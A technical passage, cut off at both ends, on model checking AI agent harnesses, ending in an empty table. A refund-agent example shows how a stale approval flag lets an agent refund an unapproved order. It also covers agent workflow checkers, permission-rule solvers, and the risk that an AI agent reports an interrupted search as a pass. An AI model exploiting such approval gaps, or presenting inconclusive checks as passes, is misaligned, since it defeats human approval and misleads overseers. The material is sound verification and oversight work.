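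TLC performs this kind of search. Zucker, a programmer who works on verifying low-level code, shows a complete run from September 2026 on a model of a clock, using a deliberately wrong invariant that allows only the hours 1 to 11. TLC reports that the invariant fails, prints the two states 11 and 12 with the action between them, and saves the counterexample as a JSON file, which another program could turn into a test. With several worker threads, TLC may return a path slightly longer than the shortest.

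If the checker continues past the first violation, it reaches 27 of the refund model's 96 possible states, and eight of those 27 break the rule. The shortest violating path may not be the most natural one. The agent might instead select A, get approval, refund A, select B and refund B. These five actions exploit the same defect and look like an ordinary conversation with a customer who has two complaints, so a tester may do better to start with them.

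If the search finds no violation, it ends when the queue is empty. The careless version of the model, in which *Select* clears the flag, has 31 reachable states. All of them satisfy the invariant, and the last new ones appear after seven actions.

### Bounded model checking

A checker can also leave the search to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. In bounded model checking, the engineer picks a number of steps k and the checker writes a single formula for "some path of at most k steps violates the property". Let Init(s) mean that s is a starting state, R(s, t) that the model can go from s to t in one step, and P(s) that s satisfies the invariant. The formula is

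Init(s_0) ∧ R(s_0, s_1) ∧ … ∧ R(s_(k−1), s_k) ∧ (¬P(s_0) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(s_k)).

The first part makes s_0, …, s_k a path of the model, and the bracket at the end requires at least one state on that path to break the rule. If the solver finds values for the states that satisfy the formula, those values are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, no violation occurs within k steps.

Each state of the refund model takes seven bits, two each for *current*, *approved* and *refunded* and one for *flag*. For k = 4, the formula describes five states, so it has 35 yes-or-no variables, and the solver finds the path in which the shop refunds B on A's approval. For k = 3, the solver finds no violating path, so an engineer who stopped there would have missed the defect.

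This method can handle models with too many states to visit one by one, because the checker never has to list them. Its weakness is that it only checks paths up to a bound of k steps. Finding no violation within that bound rules out longer violations only if every reachable state lies within k steps of the start. In the careless model k = 7 is enough, but for large models the required k is often unknown or too high. The Alloy analysis of the calendar agent had a bound of this kind.

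Induction can sometimes remove the bound. The engineer looks for a condition J that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the rule. For the careless model, J can be the following pair of conditions:

- refunded ⊆ approved;
- if *flag* is true, then *current* belongs to *approved*.

*Select* clears the flag, so the second condition cannot fail after it. *Approve* sets the flag but also adds the current order to *approved*. *Refund* runs only if the flag is true, and then the second condition guarantees that the order is approved. J therefore holds after any number of steps, and a solver can confirm this by checking single steps. In the faulty model, the proof fails at *Select*, which changes *current* but leaves the flag true. The failed proof locates the programming mistake, whereas the counterexample only shows its effect one action later, when B is refunded. In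 larger models, finding J is the difficult part.

### Workflow graphs: Agentproof

*Agentproof*, published in March 2026, applies product search to agents without needing a hand-written model. It extracts an agent's workflow from code written with any of four agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. The workflow is a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a language model query, a tool call, a routing decision or a human review, and whose edges show which step may follow which. LangGraph programs list the nodes and edges explicitly. For the other frameworks, *Agentproof* must reconstruct them from an ordered list of tasks, a rota of speakers or nested sub-agents.

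Agentproof then runs six checks on the structure of the graph:

1. Every exit is reachable from the start.
2. Every reachable node can still reach some exit.
3. No node other than an exit is a dead end.
4. All edges out of a routing node carry conditions.
5. The graph contains a human step.
6. Every tool node names its tools.

In a stricter version of the human-step check, the user names some sensitive tools, and every path to them must pass through a human step. Agentproof tests this by deleting all human nodes and checking whether a sensitive tool is still reachable from the start. When a check fails, Agentproof returns a path to the defect if it can. In an email-sorting workflow, for example, the path led from the start through classification and routing to a node that drafted a reply. It stopped there because the developer had forgotten to connect this node to the one that sends email.

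Users can write rules about order as formulas in seven forms: a never happens; b follows a before a happens again; a holds until b; b follows a within k steps; several actions follow each other in a chain; two rules both hold; at least one of two rules holds. Agentproof turns each formula into an automaton and searches the product of the graph and the automaton breadth-first, with parent pointers.

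The researchers wrote the 18 workflows used in the evaluation, each with 5 to 12 nodes, and put typical mistakes in them. Five workflows had structural defects: two had dead ends, one looped without reaching its exit, one had a routing node with unconditional edges, and one had a tool node without a tool. Ten had no human step, although some of these did low-risk work that arguably needs none. Since the researchers chose the mistakes, the results show that the tool detects such defects but don't measure how common they are in practice.

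The researchers also wrote 15 rules about order and compared the product search with 180 random traces, ten for each workflow. The search found the violations that appeared in the traces for forbidden tools and for actions that must follow others. It also found a missing review after an email draft, which did not appear in the traces. No product had more than 24 states. On artificial graphs, the structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds for 50 nodes, 4 milliseconds for 1,000 and 105 milliseconds for 5,000, so they are fast enough for workflows of realistic size.

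False alarms may be a bigger problem. Agentproof assumes that the agent can take any conditional edge at any time, so it misses no path in the graph but may report paths that the conditions rule out. The evaluation did not measure how often this happens. The LangGraph extractor also identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names. A human review step with a different name causes a false alarm, and a node called "human_readable_summary" would presumably be treated as a human step.

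A more serious gap is that none of the seven forms directly expresses "b only after a", the pattern of the shop's rule. The "until" form comes closest, but it cannot express "until approval, no refund" because the language allows "not" only in the rule that something never happens. One of the 15 rules is meant to ensure that deployments have approval, and it reads "deploy, then eventually approve". By the definition of this form, its monitor reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before any approval has followed the first, so an agent that deploys once without any approval passes. *Agentproof* reports that all 15 rules fit the seven forms, but at least this one fits only because it no longer expresses the requirement.

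### A faulty refund agent that passes

The strict human-step check does express "b only after a" when a is a human step, so it is the natural choice for the shop. Suppose the shop rebuilds its agent as this workflow:

```
start -> select order -> human approval -> agent
agent -> change order -> agent
agent -> issue refund -> exit
```

Every path to "issue refund" goes through "human approval". If Agentproof deletes the approval node, only the start and "select order" remain reachable, so the check passes.

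The defect remains if the harness keeps its single flag. The agent selects order A, a person approves it, and the agent then switches to order B and issues a refund for B. The graph allows this path because it passes through the approval node before the refund. Its nodes have no arguments, so the graph records that an approval happened but not which order it was for. A correct formula for "refund only after approval" would also pass if it named only the tools.

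The graph could represent the difference if it had separate nodes for each order. The modeller would have to write "approve A", "approve B", "refund A" and "refund B" and keep track of the flag, which would recreate the refund model. Agentproof can find a refund route that has no approval step, and doing so takes almost no effort. But to check rules that depend on the data in a tool call, the shop needs a model with that data in its state.

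### Solver queries over permission rules

Some tools run a solver on an agent's permission rules instead of searching for paths. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, checks each outbound request against such rules. It includes a prover that, according to NVIDIA (2026), checks whether a set of permissions stays within a ceiling the organisation has set.

This is useful because the permissions of a long-running agent change. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains how an agent can propose a new rule after OpenShell has blocked a request, and how a developer then approves or rejects it. A developer who reads many such proposals may overlook that one of them allows too much. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces the use of Z3, a widely used solver, for these changes. The basic query concerns containment: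 does a request r exist such that

allowed(r) ∧ ¬ceiling(r)?

A network request consists of a host, a port, the program that sends it, a method such as GET or POST, and a path on the server. The solver looks for a request r that the new rules allow but the ceiling forbids, and returns it if one exists. If none exists, the new rules stay within the ceiling for every possible request. NVIDIA's product page, *OpenShell*, promises either a proof that the permissions remain within the boundary or a concrete action that exceeds it. Suppose the ceiling lets the shop's agent read from the payment provider but not write to it, and a proposed rule allows every method on addresses that begin with "/orders". The solver could then return a POST request to "/orders/17/refund".

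Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a similar checker, also built on Z3, for rules in Google's Common Expression Language. The paper's motivation is that AI agents now write such rules and may fit them too closely to the existing unit tests.

A containment query returns a single forbidden request rather than a sequence of steps, so it cannot find the defect in the refund harness. A refund for B is the same kind of request as a refund for A, and the rules must allow both because either may be legitimate. Whether a particular refund is legitimate depends on what happened before it. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, cites future support for rules about time and order as one reason for adopting Cedar, an open language for permission rules.

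The harness could supply the missing history by attaching the set of approved orders to each request. A permission rule could then allow a refund only if its order is in that set, and a solver could confirm that no request bypasses the rule. The shop would still need a search over paths to show that the harness maintains the set correctly, for instance when two approvals arrive at once.

### Choosing a checker

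TLC is the obvious choice for the refund agent. The model is already written in TLA+, uses sets, and has few states, so an exhaustive breadth-first search finishes almost at once and returns a short path.

SPIN is a better fit for several agents or services that exchange messages. Gerard Holzmann and others at Bell Labs began developing it in 1980. It accepts any LTL formula, and it is fast because it generates a C program to search each particular model. By default it searches depth-first, following one path as far as it goes before trying another, so its first counterexample can be much longer than necessary. The options for finding shorter paths are worth turning on when the counterexample will be used to test an agent.

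TLC and SPIN visit states one at a time. nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV, represents sets of states by formulas and also offers bounded model checking. It suits models with many yes-or-no variables, such as a harness with dozens of independent permissions, and it can handle integers with no fixed upper limit. Its input language is closer to a circuit description than to a program, so describing a harness takes more effort.

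*Agentproof* describes this kind of effort as the main obstacle to using general model checkers, and gives about sixty lines of Promela for the eight-node email workflow. The objection is much weaker now that a language model can draft that much code in moments. Most of the remaining work is checking that the draft matches the harness.

CBMC is a bounded model checker that reads C code directly, so it needs no separate model. It unrolls the program's loops a fixed number of times and uses a solver to look for inputs that violate an assertion. Few agent harnesses are written in C, but Kani, a tool built on CBMC, does the same for Rust. Either is worth considering if one small function decides whether to run or refuse a tool call. An engineer can then call this function in a loop with arbitrary tool calls and assert after each one that every refunded order has approval, and any counterexample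 will come from the code itself.

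## Keeping the number of states within reach

The refund model has two orders, and TLC searches it almost at once. A real agent may handle many more. Each extra order adds a value to *current* and doubles the number of possible values of both *approved* and *refunded*. With n orders, the four variables have n + 1, 2, 2^n and 2^n possible values, so the model has at most

2(n + 1)4^n

states. This comes to 96 for two orders, about 23 million for ten and about 4.6 × 10^13 for twenty. At a million states a second, a checker would need almost a year and a half for twenty orders. The free choice that replaces the language model is not to blame for this state explosion, because it adds steps between states but no variables.

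These figures are upper bounds. They count every combination of values, whether or not a path leads to it. Suppose the shop repairs its harness so that selecting an order clears the flag. Every refunded order is then also an approved one, so an order has three possible statuses instead of four: not approved, approved, or approved and refunded. After the first selection there are n choices for *current*. With the flag off, the orders can have any of 3^n combinations of statuses. With the flag on, the current order must be approved, which leaves 2 · 3^(n−1). Together with the starting state, the repaired model has

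1 + n(3^n + 2 · 3^(n−1)) = 1 + 5n · 3^(n−1)

reachable states. That is 31 for two orders, 984,151 for ten and about 1.2 × 10^11 for twenty, which is far below the bound but still roughly triples with every order.

Finding a bug often takes much less computation than ruling one out. In the unrepaired model with twenty orders, about 2.2 × 10^13 states are reachable, but a breadth-first search finds an unapproved refund four actions from the start, after seeing at most 1,581 states. Ruling out unsafe paths requires searching every reachable state, so state explosion matters most after the repair, when the shop wants to know whether any unsafe paths are left.

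### Smaller bounds

The simplest way to reduce the number of states is to check fewer orders. Two are enough to reveal the flag defect, but other defects need more. Suppose a harness kept its approvals in a list with room for five, and a programming mistake let every refund through once the list was full. A check would need six orders to find the mistake. An engineer who picks a small bound should have some reason to think that if the rule can fail at all, it can fail within that bound.

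How the model handles reaching a bound also matters. In TraceFix, Xia and colleagues limited each message queue between agents to three messages and treated a fourth as a violation, so the checker reports any design that exceeds the limit. If a full queue made the sender wait instead, the model would leave out every path with a longer queue, and the checker would not report the omission.

### Symmetry

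Orders A and B differ only in name. If a path leads to a state where a person has approved A and the shop has refunded B, swapping the names gives a path to the state where a person has approved B and the shop has refunded A. The checker needs to explore only one of the two. With ten such orders, this symmetry reduction can merge up to 10! = 3,628,800 states into one.

Then only the number of orders with each status matters. In the upper bound, an order can be approved or not and refunded or not, which makes four statuses. If no order is selected, ten interchangeable orders can be spread over four statuses in 286 ways. If one is selected, it has four possible statuses and the other nine can be spread in 220 ways. The flag doubles the count, so the 23,068,672 possible states fall to 2(286 + 4 · 220) = 2,332.

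| Orders | Possible states | Possible, with symmetry | Reachable after the repair | Reachable, with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 52 | 31 | 16 |
| 10 | 23,068,672 | 2,332 | 984,151 | 276 |
| 20 | 4.6 × 10^13 | 15,862 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 1,051 |

Symmetry reduction doesn't change the result of the check as long as the orders are interchangeable in the starting state, the actions and the property. If the harness treats refunds above 100 pounds differently, the checker can safely swap two large orders or two small ones, but not a large one with a small one. In TLC, the engineer declares which values are interchangeable. TLC doesn't verify this declaration, so a wrong one can hide a violation. TLC can also miss violations of liveness properties when symmetry reduction is on.

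TLC's symmetry reduction is slow for large sets because it tries every permutation to choose the state that represents each group of equivalent states. For ten orders, it is better to rewrite the model so that it counts the orders in each status. The counterexample then no longer names the orders, so somebody must add the names back before testing the agent.

### Partial-order reduction

Suppose the shop runs ten conversations at once. Each has its own order and flag, and consists of selecting the order, getting approval and refunding it. These three steps take a conversation through four states. The checker considers every way of interleaving the steps of the ten conversations, so together they have 4^10 = 1,048,576 states.

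Most of this work is unnecessary. Approving order A and then refunding order B leads to the same state as refunding B first and then approving A. With partial-order reduction, the checker explores one sequence of such independent actions and skips the rest. To check the rule for order A, it can finish the nine other conversations before running the one about A, visiting only 31 states.

The actions must be independent. If the conversations share a refund budget, one payment may cause the harness to reject the next, so the checker has to try both orders. Rules that count steps also cause problems. The calendar agent's rule that an email must directly follow each update can fail because another agent acts in between, and a checker that skips interleavings may skip the one that breaks the rule. SPIN applies partial-order reduction by default, while TLC does not offer it. A single refund agent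 would gain little from it, since all its actions use *current* or the flag.

### Symbolic search

A symbolic checker such as nuXmv represents whole sets of states as formulas and computes the formula for all the successors of a set in one operation. For twenty orders, the condition refunded ⊆ approved consists of twenty short clauses, each meaning "this order is approved or not refunded", but about 3.5 billion pairs of approved and refunded sets satisfy it.

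The time and memory needed now depend on the size of the formula, which is hard to predict. One common way to store formulas is a binary decision diagram, which tests yes-or-no variables in a fixed sequence. If the diagram tests each order's approval and refund next to each other, it needs 40 nodes for this condition. If it tests all twenty approvals first, it needs about two million nodes for the same condition because it must distinguish every possible set of approved orders.

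Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, describes similar "performance cliffs", where a simple change to a formula makes a check that took under a second time out. Helwer considers state-by-state search technically obsolete since symbolic methods arrived in the mid-1990s, and recalls that people who check processor designs found it laughable that anyone still used it. State-by-state search survives because any software engineer can understand breadth-first search. If a search takes too long, the engineer can estimate the number of states and see which variable to cut. This is an advantage for a team that builds agents and has no verification specialist.

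### Abstraction refined by counterexamples

A model can also shrink by treating many states as one. It is hard to know in advance which differences between states matter, and Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, use failed checks to find out. Their method, usually called CEGAR, works as follows:

1. A program collects the conditions that occur in the model and in the property. It merges all states for which these conditions have the same truth values.
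2. The checker searches the merged model. This model has a step from one merged state to another whenever some original state in the first leads to some original state in the second, so it is an over-approximation. If it satisfies the property, the original model does too, and the work is finished.
3. If the checker finds a counterexample, it replays it in the original model, keeping track of all the original states that can follow the path so far. If some state can follow it to the end, the counterexample is real.
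4. If no state can, the path is spurious. The merged state where it breaks off mixes original states that the path reaches but that cannot continue with others that could continue but that the path does not reach. The program splits this merged state to separate them and returns to step 2.

For order B in the repaired refund model, the conditions reduce to whether any order is selected, whether the flag is set, whether a person has approved B and whether the shop has refunded B. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 merged states, however many orders there are. The merged states don't record which order is selected, so the merged model allows a path in which the agent selects an order, gets approval for something other than B and then refunds B.

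The replay stops at the refund because only a state with B selected could refund B, and the states that the path actually reaches have another order selected. The program splits this merged state according to whether B is selected, bringing the total to 17 merged states. In the second round, no path leads to an unapproved refund of B. Since B could be any order, the rule holds for every order.

With the unrepaired harness, the first round is the same. The second round returns a path in which the agent selects another order, gets approval, then selects B and refunds B. This time the replay succeeds, and the checker reports the flag defect.

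Clarke and colleagues tried CEGAR on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 one-bit memory cells, and so up to 2^500 states. Neither their improved version of NuSMV nor another recent checker could handle the design, but CEGAR found a subtle error in it after three refinements. CEGAR may not always work this well. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a spurious path is NP-hard, so their program uses a reasonably good split instead. In the worst case, the splitting continues until the merged model is as large as the original.

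Like any other added detail about the harness, CEGAR cannot remove a path that the harness permits but the language model would never take.

### A proof for any number of orders

Induction gives the same result without any search. The proof for the careless model also works for the repaired harness, because selecting an order clears the flag in both. It adds a second condition to the shop's rule, that the current order is approved whenever the flag is set. Without this condition, the proof would have to cover a state in which the flag is set and B is selected, but a person has approved only A and the shop has refunded nothing. This state satisfies the rule, but a refund in the next step would break it. No path of the repaired model reaches this state, but induction over single steps can't rule it out from the shop's rule alone.

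The proof never mentions the number of orders, so it covers two, twenty or a million.

A proof about a real harness may need dozens of such extra conditions. Finding them used to make proofs too expensive for most projects, but AI has changed that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Work of this kind used to take experts years.

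Helwer argues that cheap proofs weaken the case for checking models state by state. Engineers used to choose between proving a system correct with great effort and model checking it, which gave perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort. Proofs about systems tend to need many tedious steps and little deep mathematics, which suits automatic provers. If a company can buy such a proof, even an incomprehensible one, model checking is less attractive. Helwer sees two other uses for enumerating states, generating tests and judging whether traces are correct, but finds both very laborious to connect to existing software.

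The argument is convincing for clean results but much weaker for someone looking for unsafe paths. A failed proof may mean that the rule is false or only that nobody has found the right extra condition, and either way the tester gets no sequence of tool calls to try. Connecting tests to software should also take less work for an agent's harness, which already receives its inputs as separate, structured tool calls. A proof about the harness's design also still needs a model. Tolmach and Klaus think that modelling and specification are now the bottleneck, and they point out that a finished model is valuable even before anyone proves anything, for instance as a reference for regression tests.

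### TraceFix: model sizes in practice

TraceFix, published in May 2026, gives the best picture of the size that models of groups of agents reach. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the task description, declares the agents, locks and message channels, and writes each agent's steps in PlusCal. TLC then checks for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and locks or messages left over at the end. If TLC finds a violation, Claude uses the counterexample to edit the steps, and TLC checks them again. The final steps go into the agents' prompts.

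Xia and colleagues tested this on 48 tasks from 16 scenarios, such as software development, medical consultation and chip manufacturing. Most tasks had between three and seven agents. The models ranged from 30 states, for a small software pipeline, to 7.7 million, for a group of seven agents writing a survey paper. TLC finished every search within 60 seconds, with a median of under one second. The three searches that took more than 30 seconds all covered over two million states, so the number of states affects search time, even if the density of locks and messages does too. Xia and colleagues, however, conclude that search time does not track the number of states.

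Thirty of the 48 designs (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 for easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 for hard ones. The other 18 designs needed between one and four repairs each. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five with searches that timed out, three with syntax errors and one with unread messages. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt, so the difficulty came from messages.

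In the first design for the survey paper, the agent that prepared the figures stopped after serving one request from each of four researchers. TLC found a 97-step counterexample in which the reviewer sent a section back for revision and the researcher asked for new figures after the figures agent had stopped. The researcher was left waiting for a reply, and soon the reviewer and the editor were waiting too. In the repaired design, the figures agent continues until every researcher reports being finished. Xia and colleagues remark that manual testing usually misses bugs like this, which is plausible for a path this long.

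To see whether the repairs helped real agents, the researchers ran 15 tasks with both a design that had failed the check and one that had passed, using the same software. Deadlock or livelock, in which agents stay busy without making progress, fell from 31.1% of runs (42 of 135) to 14.1% (19 of 135). The average share of objectives completed rose from 72.6% to 82.1%, and the difference was largest when the researchers made tools fail on purpose. Since only the design changed, this is good evidence that counterexamples from a model can point to trouble in real runs, but agents still sometimes got stuck with a design that TLC had passed.

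In one software task, TLC found that a developer and a build agent could deadlock, each holding a lock that the other needed. The agents never deadlocked in nine real runs of this faulty design. The only sign of the fault was that, with two tool failures per run, they completed 70.8% of the objectives, compared with 100% for the repaired design.

A larger experiment compared four ways of running the agents on all 48 tasks. The table gives the results for the language model gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row.

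| How the agents coordinate | Average share of objectives | Runs with all objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked design in the prompt; software rejects undeclared messages and locks | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked design in the prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Software manages all messages and locks | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room without a design | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

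The strictest software had the fewest deadlocks but completed far less work than the first arrangement, because it could not adapt when a tool failed. When Xia and colleagues switched to a weaker language model, gpt-5-nano, the share of objectives completed fell by about 15 percentage points in the two arrangements with enforcing software and by 30 to 36 points in the other two.

### Simplifying a model after a timeout

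All five timeouts in TraceFix came from hard tasks in which agents could retry failed steps. The remedy was to allow fewer messages in a queue or to simplify the retries in the model, while the real agents kept retrying as before. Xia and colleagues warn that such changes can remove the behaviour that the task was meant to preserve. The paired runs support this warning. In one of the tasks with timeouts, the design that passed did no better than the one that failed, and in another it did only moderately better.

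A later test supports the same conclusion. Xia and colleagues repeated the search for five hard tasks with queue limits of three, five and seven messages, allowing 300 seconds per run. Four tasks passed at every limit, but the fifth, a manufacturing task, timed out at all three, so its earlier clean result must have come from a tighter limit or a simpler model. The 60-second figure therefore applies to the final models, some of which had already lost detail.

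Unlike merging states, deleting a branch or a retry removes paths, and a clean result then covers only those that remain.

The refund model makes a simplification of this kind by combining the agent's request and the staff member's answer in one step, *Approve*. A more faithful model would separate them and add a variable for the order awaiting an answer. This variable would have n + 1 possible values, so for ten orders the upper bound on the number of states would rise from 23 million to 254 million. An engineer whose search timed out might well merge the two steps again.

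But if the harness lets the agent continue while it waits, the separate steps allow an unapproved refund even after the repair:

```
select A
request approval for A
select B          (this clears the flag)
a person approves A   (this sets the flag again)
refund B
```

The harness has no record that the late answer was about A. The model with the merged step passes the check, and its proof by induction is correct, but the shop can still lose the money.

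### When a search hits its limit

Model checkers often stop before they have explored every state. By default, *tla-checker 0.4.3*, a small model checker for TLA+, explores at most a million states and paths of at most 100 steps. Its quick mode stops at 10,000 states. The repaired refund model, still with approval as a single step, just fits within the default limits with ten orders, but with eleven it has 3,247,696 reachable states. A breadth-first search of the eleven-order model would hit the million-state limit while exploring the seventeenth action, although reaching every state takes up to 34 actions.

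A search that stops early without finding a violation is inconclusive, and should be reported as such, never as a pass. The risk of misreporting is greater when an AI agent runs the checker and summarises the result, because "no violation found" is true of both complete and interrupted searches. *tla-mcp*, which lets agents use the same checker as a tool, requires a limit on states, depth and time for every check. It has a separate result for a search that reached a limit, and its instructions to the agent are to treat this result "as inconclusive, not as a pass".

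A breadth-first search that is interrupted has still covered every path up to a certain length. For the refund agent, an accurate report would be, "The model has eleven orders and treats approval as one step. The search found no violation within 16 actions. It stopped at one million states, so the result is inconclusive beyond 16 actions." An interrupted depth-first search would not support the claim about 16 actions, since it may have followed a few long paths and missed a short one. If the engineer then simplifies the model and the search finishes, the report should also list what the engineer removed.

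## Why the language model cannot be written as a small state machine

The refund model includes the harness but replaces the language model with a free choice, because nobody knows a compact description of a language model that preserves a property like the shop's rule, and nobody can write down formally which texts are dangerous. People usually justify the replacement by saying that the language model has too many states to write down, or that an agent's behavior is undecidable. These arguments don't work as they stand, because checkers have handled enormous state spaces before, and the proof of undecidability assumes unlimited memory, while a language model is a finite machine.

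### A finite machine with 10^5000 states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The context has a maximum length and the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, so the number of possible states is finite. An engineer could in principle write one state for each possible context and add a step wherever one more token turns one context into another.

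With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, there are

100,000^1,000 = 10^5000

full contexts. The Fujitsu chip design that abstraction refinement could handle had at most 2^500 states, or about 3 × 10^150. A context of 200,000 tokens, which a coding agent can easily fill, gives 10^1,000,000.

Writing out this machine might add little, because softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. A machine with a step for every token that could come next therefore allows every text after every context, and so every tool call at every moment, just as the free choice does. Rounding removes some of these steps, as do settings that discard unlikely tokens. The machine rules out more if the software always takes the token with the highest score, because each context then has exactly one successor until a tool result or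 a user's message arrives.

### Large but regular state spaces

A model checker can sometimes handle a system with 10^5000 states. A memory with 1,000 cells, each holding one of 100,000 values, has exactly as many states as there are full contexts, but it is easy to check that reading a cell always returns the value last written to it. Because the cells work independently, the checker can track just one cell and record only whether it holds the last value written to it, which leaves two states. Symbolic search uses less obvious regularities of the same kind.

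For some properties, the context can be reduced just as well. If a harness checks whether the word "approved" appears anywhere in the context, a program can read the tokens one by one and remember only whether the word has appeared. In general, two contexts can share a state if every continuation has the same result after both. The size of the smallest adequate machine depends on how many groups of contexts the property distinguishes, which may be few even when there are 10^5000 contexts.

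To write the refund agent's language model as a small state machine, one would have to group contexts by whether the model goes on to request an unapproved refund, and by how later messages could change that. Nobody knows how to describe these groups without running the network. The model might request a refund after reading "My manager okayed this" but not after reading "the manager has okayed this". Abstraction refinement takes its first grouping from conditions in the program, such as whether the flag is set. A neural network's arithmetic has no such conditions, except perhaps the points at which single units switch on, and a large language model has millions of units.

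A small machine may still exist for the shop's rule, but there is no general guarantee of one. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that some transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, have no equivalent automaton of reasonable size. The proof uses a simplified transformer in which each attention step looks at exactly one other position in the text, the one with the highest score. The networks in the proof accept only texts made of numbered blocks, such as 0000a#0001b#0010a#. Each network compares every block with the one before it to check that the number has gone up by one, and it can look up the most recent earlier block with the same number. Together, these operations let it check a long computation written out row by row, where each cell has to fit the cell above it.

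For each n, Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. If a state machine accepts at least one text, it accepts one with no more symbols than the machine has states. An equivalent state machine therefore needs at least roughly 2^(2^n) states, which is over four billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10.

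The theorem shows that a small network can lack a small state machine for structural reasons. It is weaker evidence about the refund agent, because Bergsträßer and colleagues built their networks by hand to count and leave open whether training produces anything similar. Their examples also set no lower bound on the state machine's size for a language model with a context of 1,000 tokens, because a text of four billion symbols does not fit into that context.

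### Which texts are dangerous

A verifier needs precise conditions on a model's input and output. For an image classifier, it might check whether the answer stays the same when every pixel of a certain photograph changes by at most 1/255, and both conditions can be written as inequalities. For the refund agent, the output condition is easy to write because a refund call for order B is a particular piece of structured text. The input condition, that the customer falsely claims a manager has agreed, has no formula in terms of tokens. A customer can make the claim in any language or spread it over five messages. Measuring how far a message is from a harmless one does not help much either, since adding the single word "not" can reverse its meaning.

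The tester can avoid describing dangerous messages by asking whether there is any customer message after which the language model, with no approval on record, requests a refund for order B. This question is precise because the harness determines everything else in the prompt. But the answer is probably yes for every current language model, and the message that proves it may be forty tokens of gibberish. Someone defending the shop against attackers would want to know about that message, but it reveals little about what happens with ordinary customers. To exclude it, the tester would need a formal description of plausible messages, and the best description anyone has of plausible text is another language model.

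### The complexity of checking a neural network

Complexity theory describes how the work of answering such questions grows with the size of the network in the worst case. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP with exponential time, and EXPSPACE is the counterpart of PSPACE with exponential memory.

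The best-known result comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. Their networks pass numbers forward through layers of units, each of which computes ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The question is whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while the resulting output satisfies others. They show that this is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of clauses with three alternatives each. A small piece of network computes each clause:

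y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)).

The value of each clause is 1 if at least one of its three alternatives is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A final unit adds up these values, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. A program that could always determine whether a network can satisfy such constraints would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

Katz and colleagues also argue that the problem is in NP, with the input itself as the proposed solution, but they do not show that this input always has a short description. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) credit the actual proof to a 2021 paper by Sälzer and Lange. The proof works by guessing which units are switched on. With those fixed, the network is linear, and a standard method finds a suitable input in polynomial time.

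Katz and colleagues verified real networks even though the problem is NP-complete. They used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Trying every combination of units on and off would require checking 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90. Their program still proved several properties, for example that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

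Deployed networks often round their numbers to 8 bits or fewer, which is called quantisation. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, prove that checking such networks is PSPACE-hard and conclude that rounding makes the problem harder. Their proof needs constraints that can refer to individual bits, and it needs the number of bits to be part of the input, written in binary. A bit count of 1,000,000 takes only seven decimal digits to write, but a number with that many bits can hold a whole truth table, and the proof stores one there. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete for a network already rounded to its final precision, such as one that runs on 8 bits, whether or not the constraints can refer to individual bits.

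Rounding also matters because a property proved for exact numbers can fail in the rounded network. Checking the rounded network directly is possible on a small scale. Henzinger and colleagues checked a digit classifier with 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers, using an attack radius to limit how far each pixel may change. They settled all 99 cases with a radius of 1, but only 56% of cases with a radius of 4.

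*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) studies the system closest to a tool-using agent. A ReLU network picks an action based on the current state of its environment, the environment responds in one of several possible ways, and the loop repeats. Without a limit on the number of steps, no program can always decide whether such a system eventually reaches a given condition. The proof relies on states made of real numbers, because two real numbers with unlimited digits can store the entire tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Deciding whether a violation can occur within k steps is NP-complete.

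*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether there is any text that a given transformer accepts, where the transformer reads a text and returns a verdict. This problem is undecidable if the text can have any length and the numerical precision is unlimited, or even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the length. If the text has a maximum length n, the problem is decidable. It is then NP-complete if n is written in unary, with one symbol per unit of length, and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary, where a few digits can stand for an enormous length. For an agent with a context of 1,000 tokens, the NP result seems to apply, because a proposed text has at most 1,000 tokens and a single run of the network shows whether it is accepted.

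| Question | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
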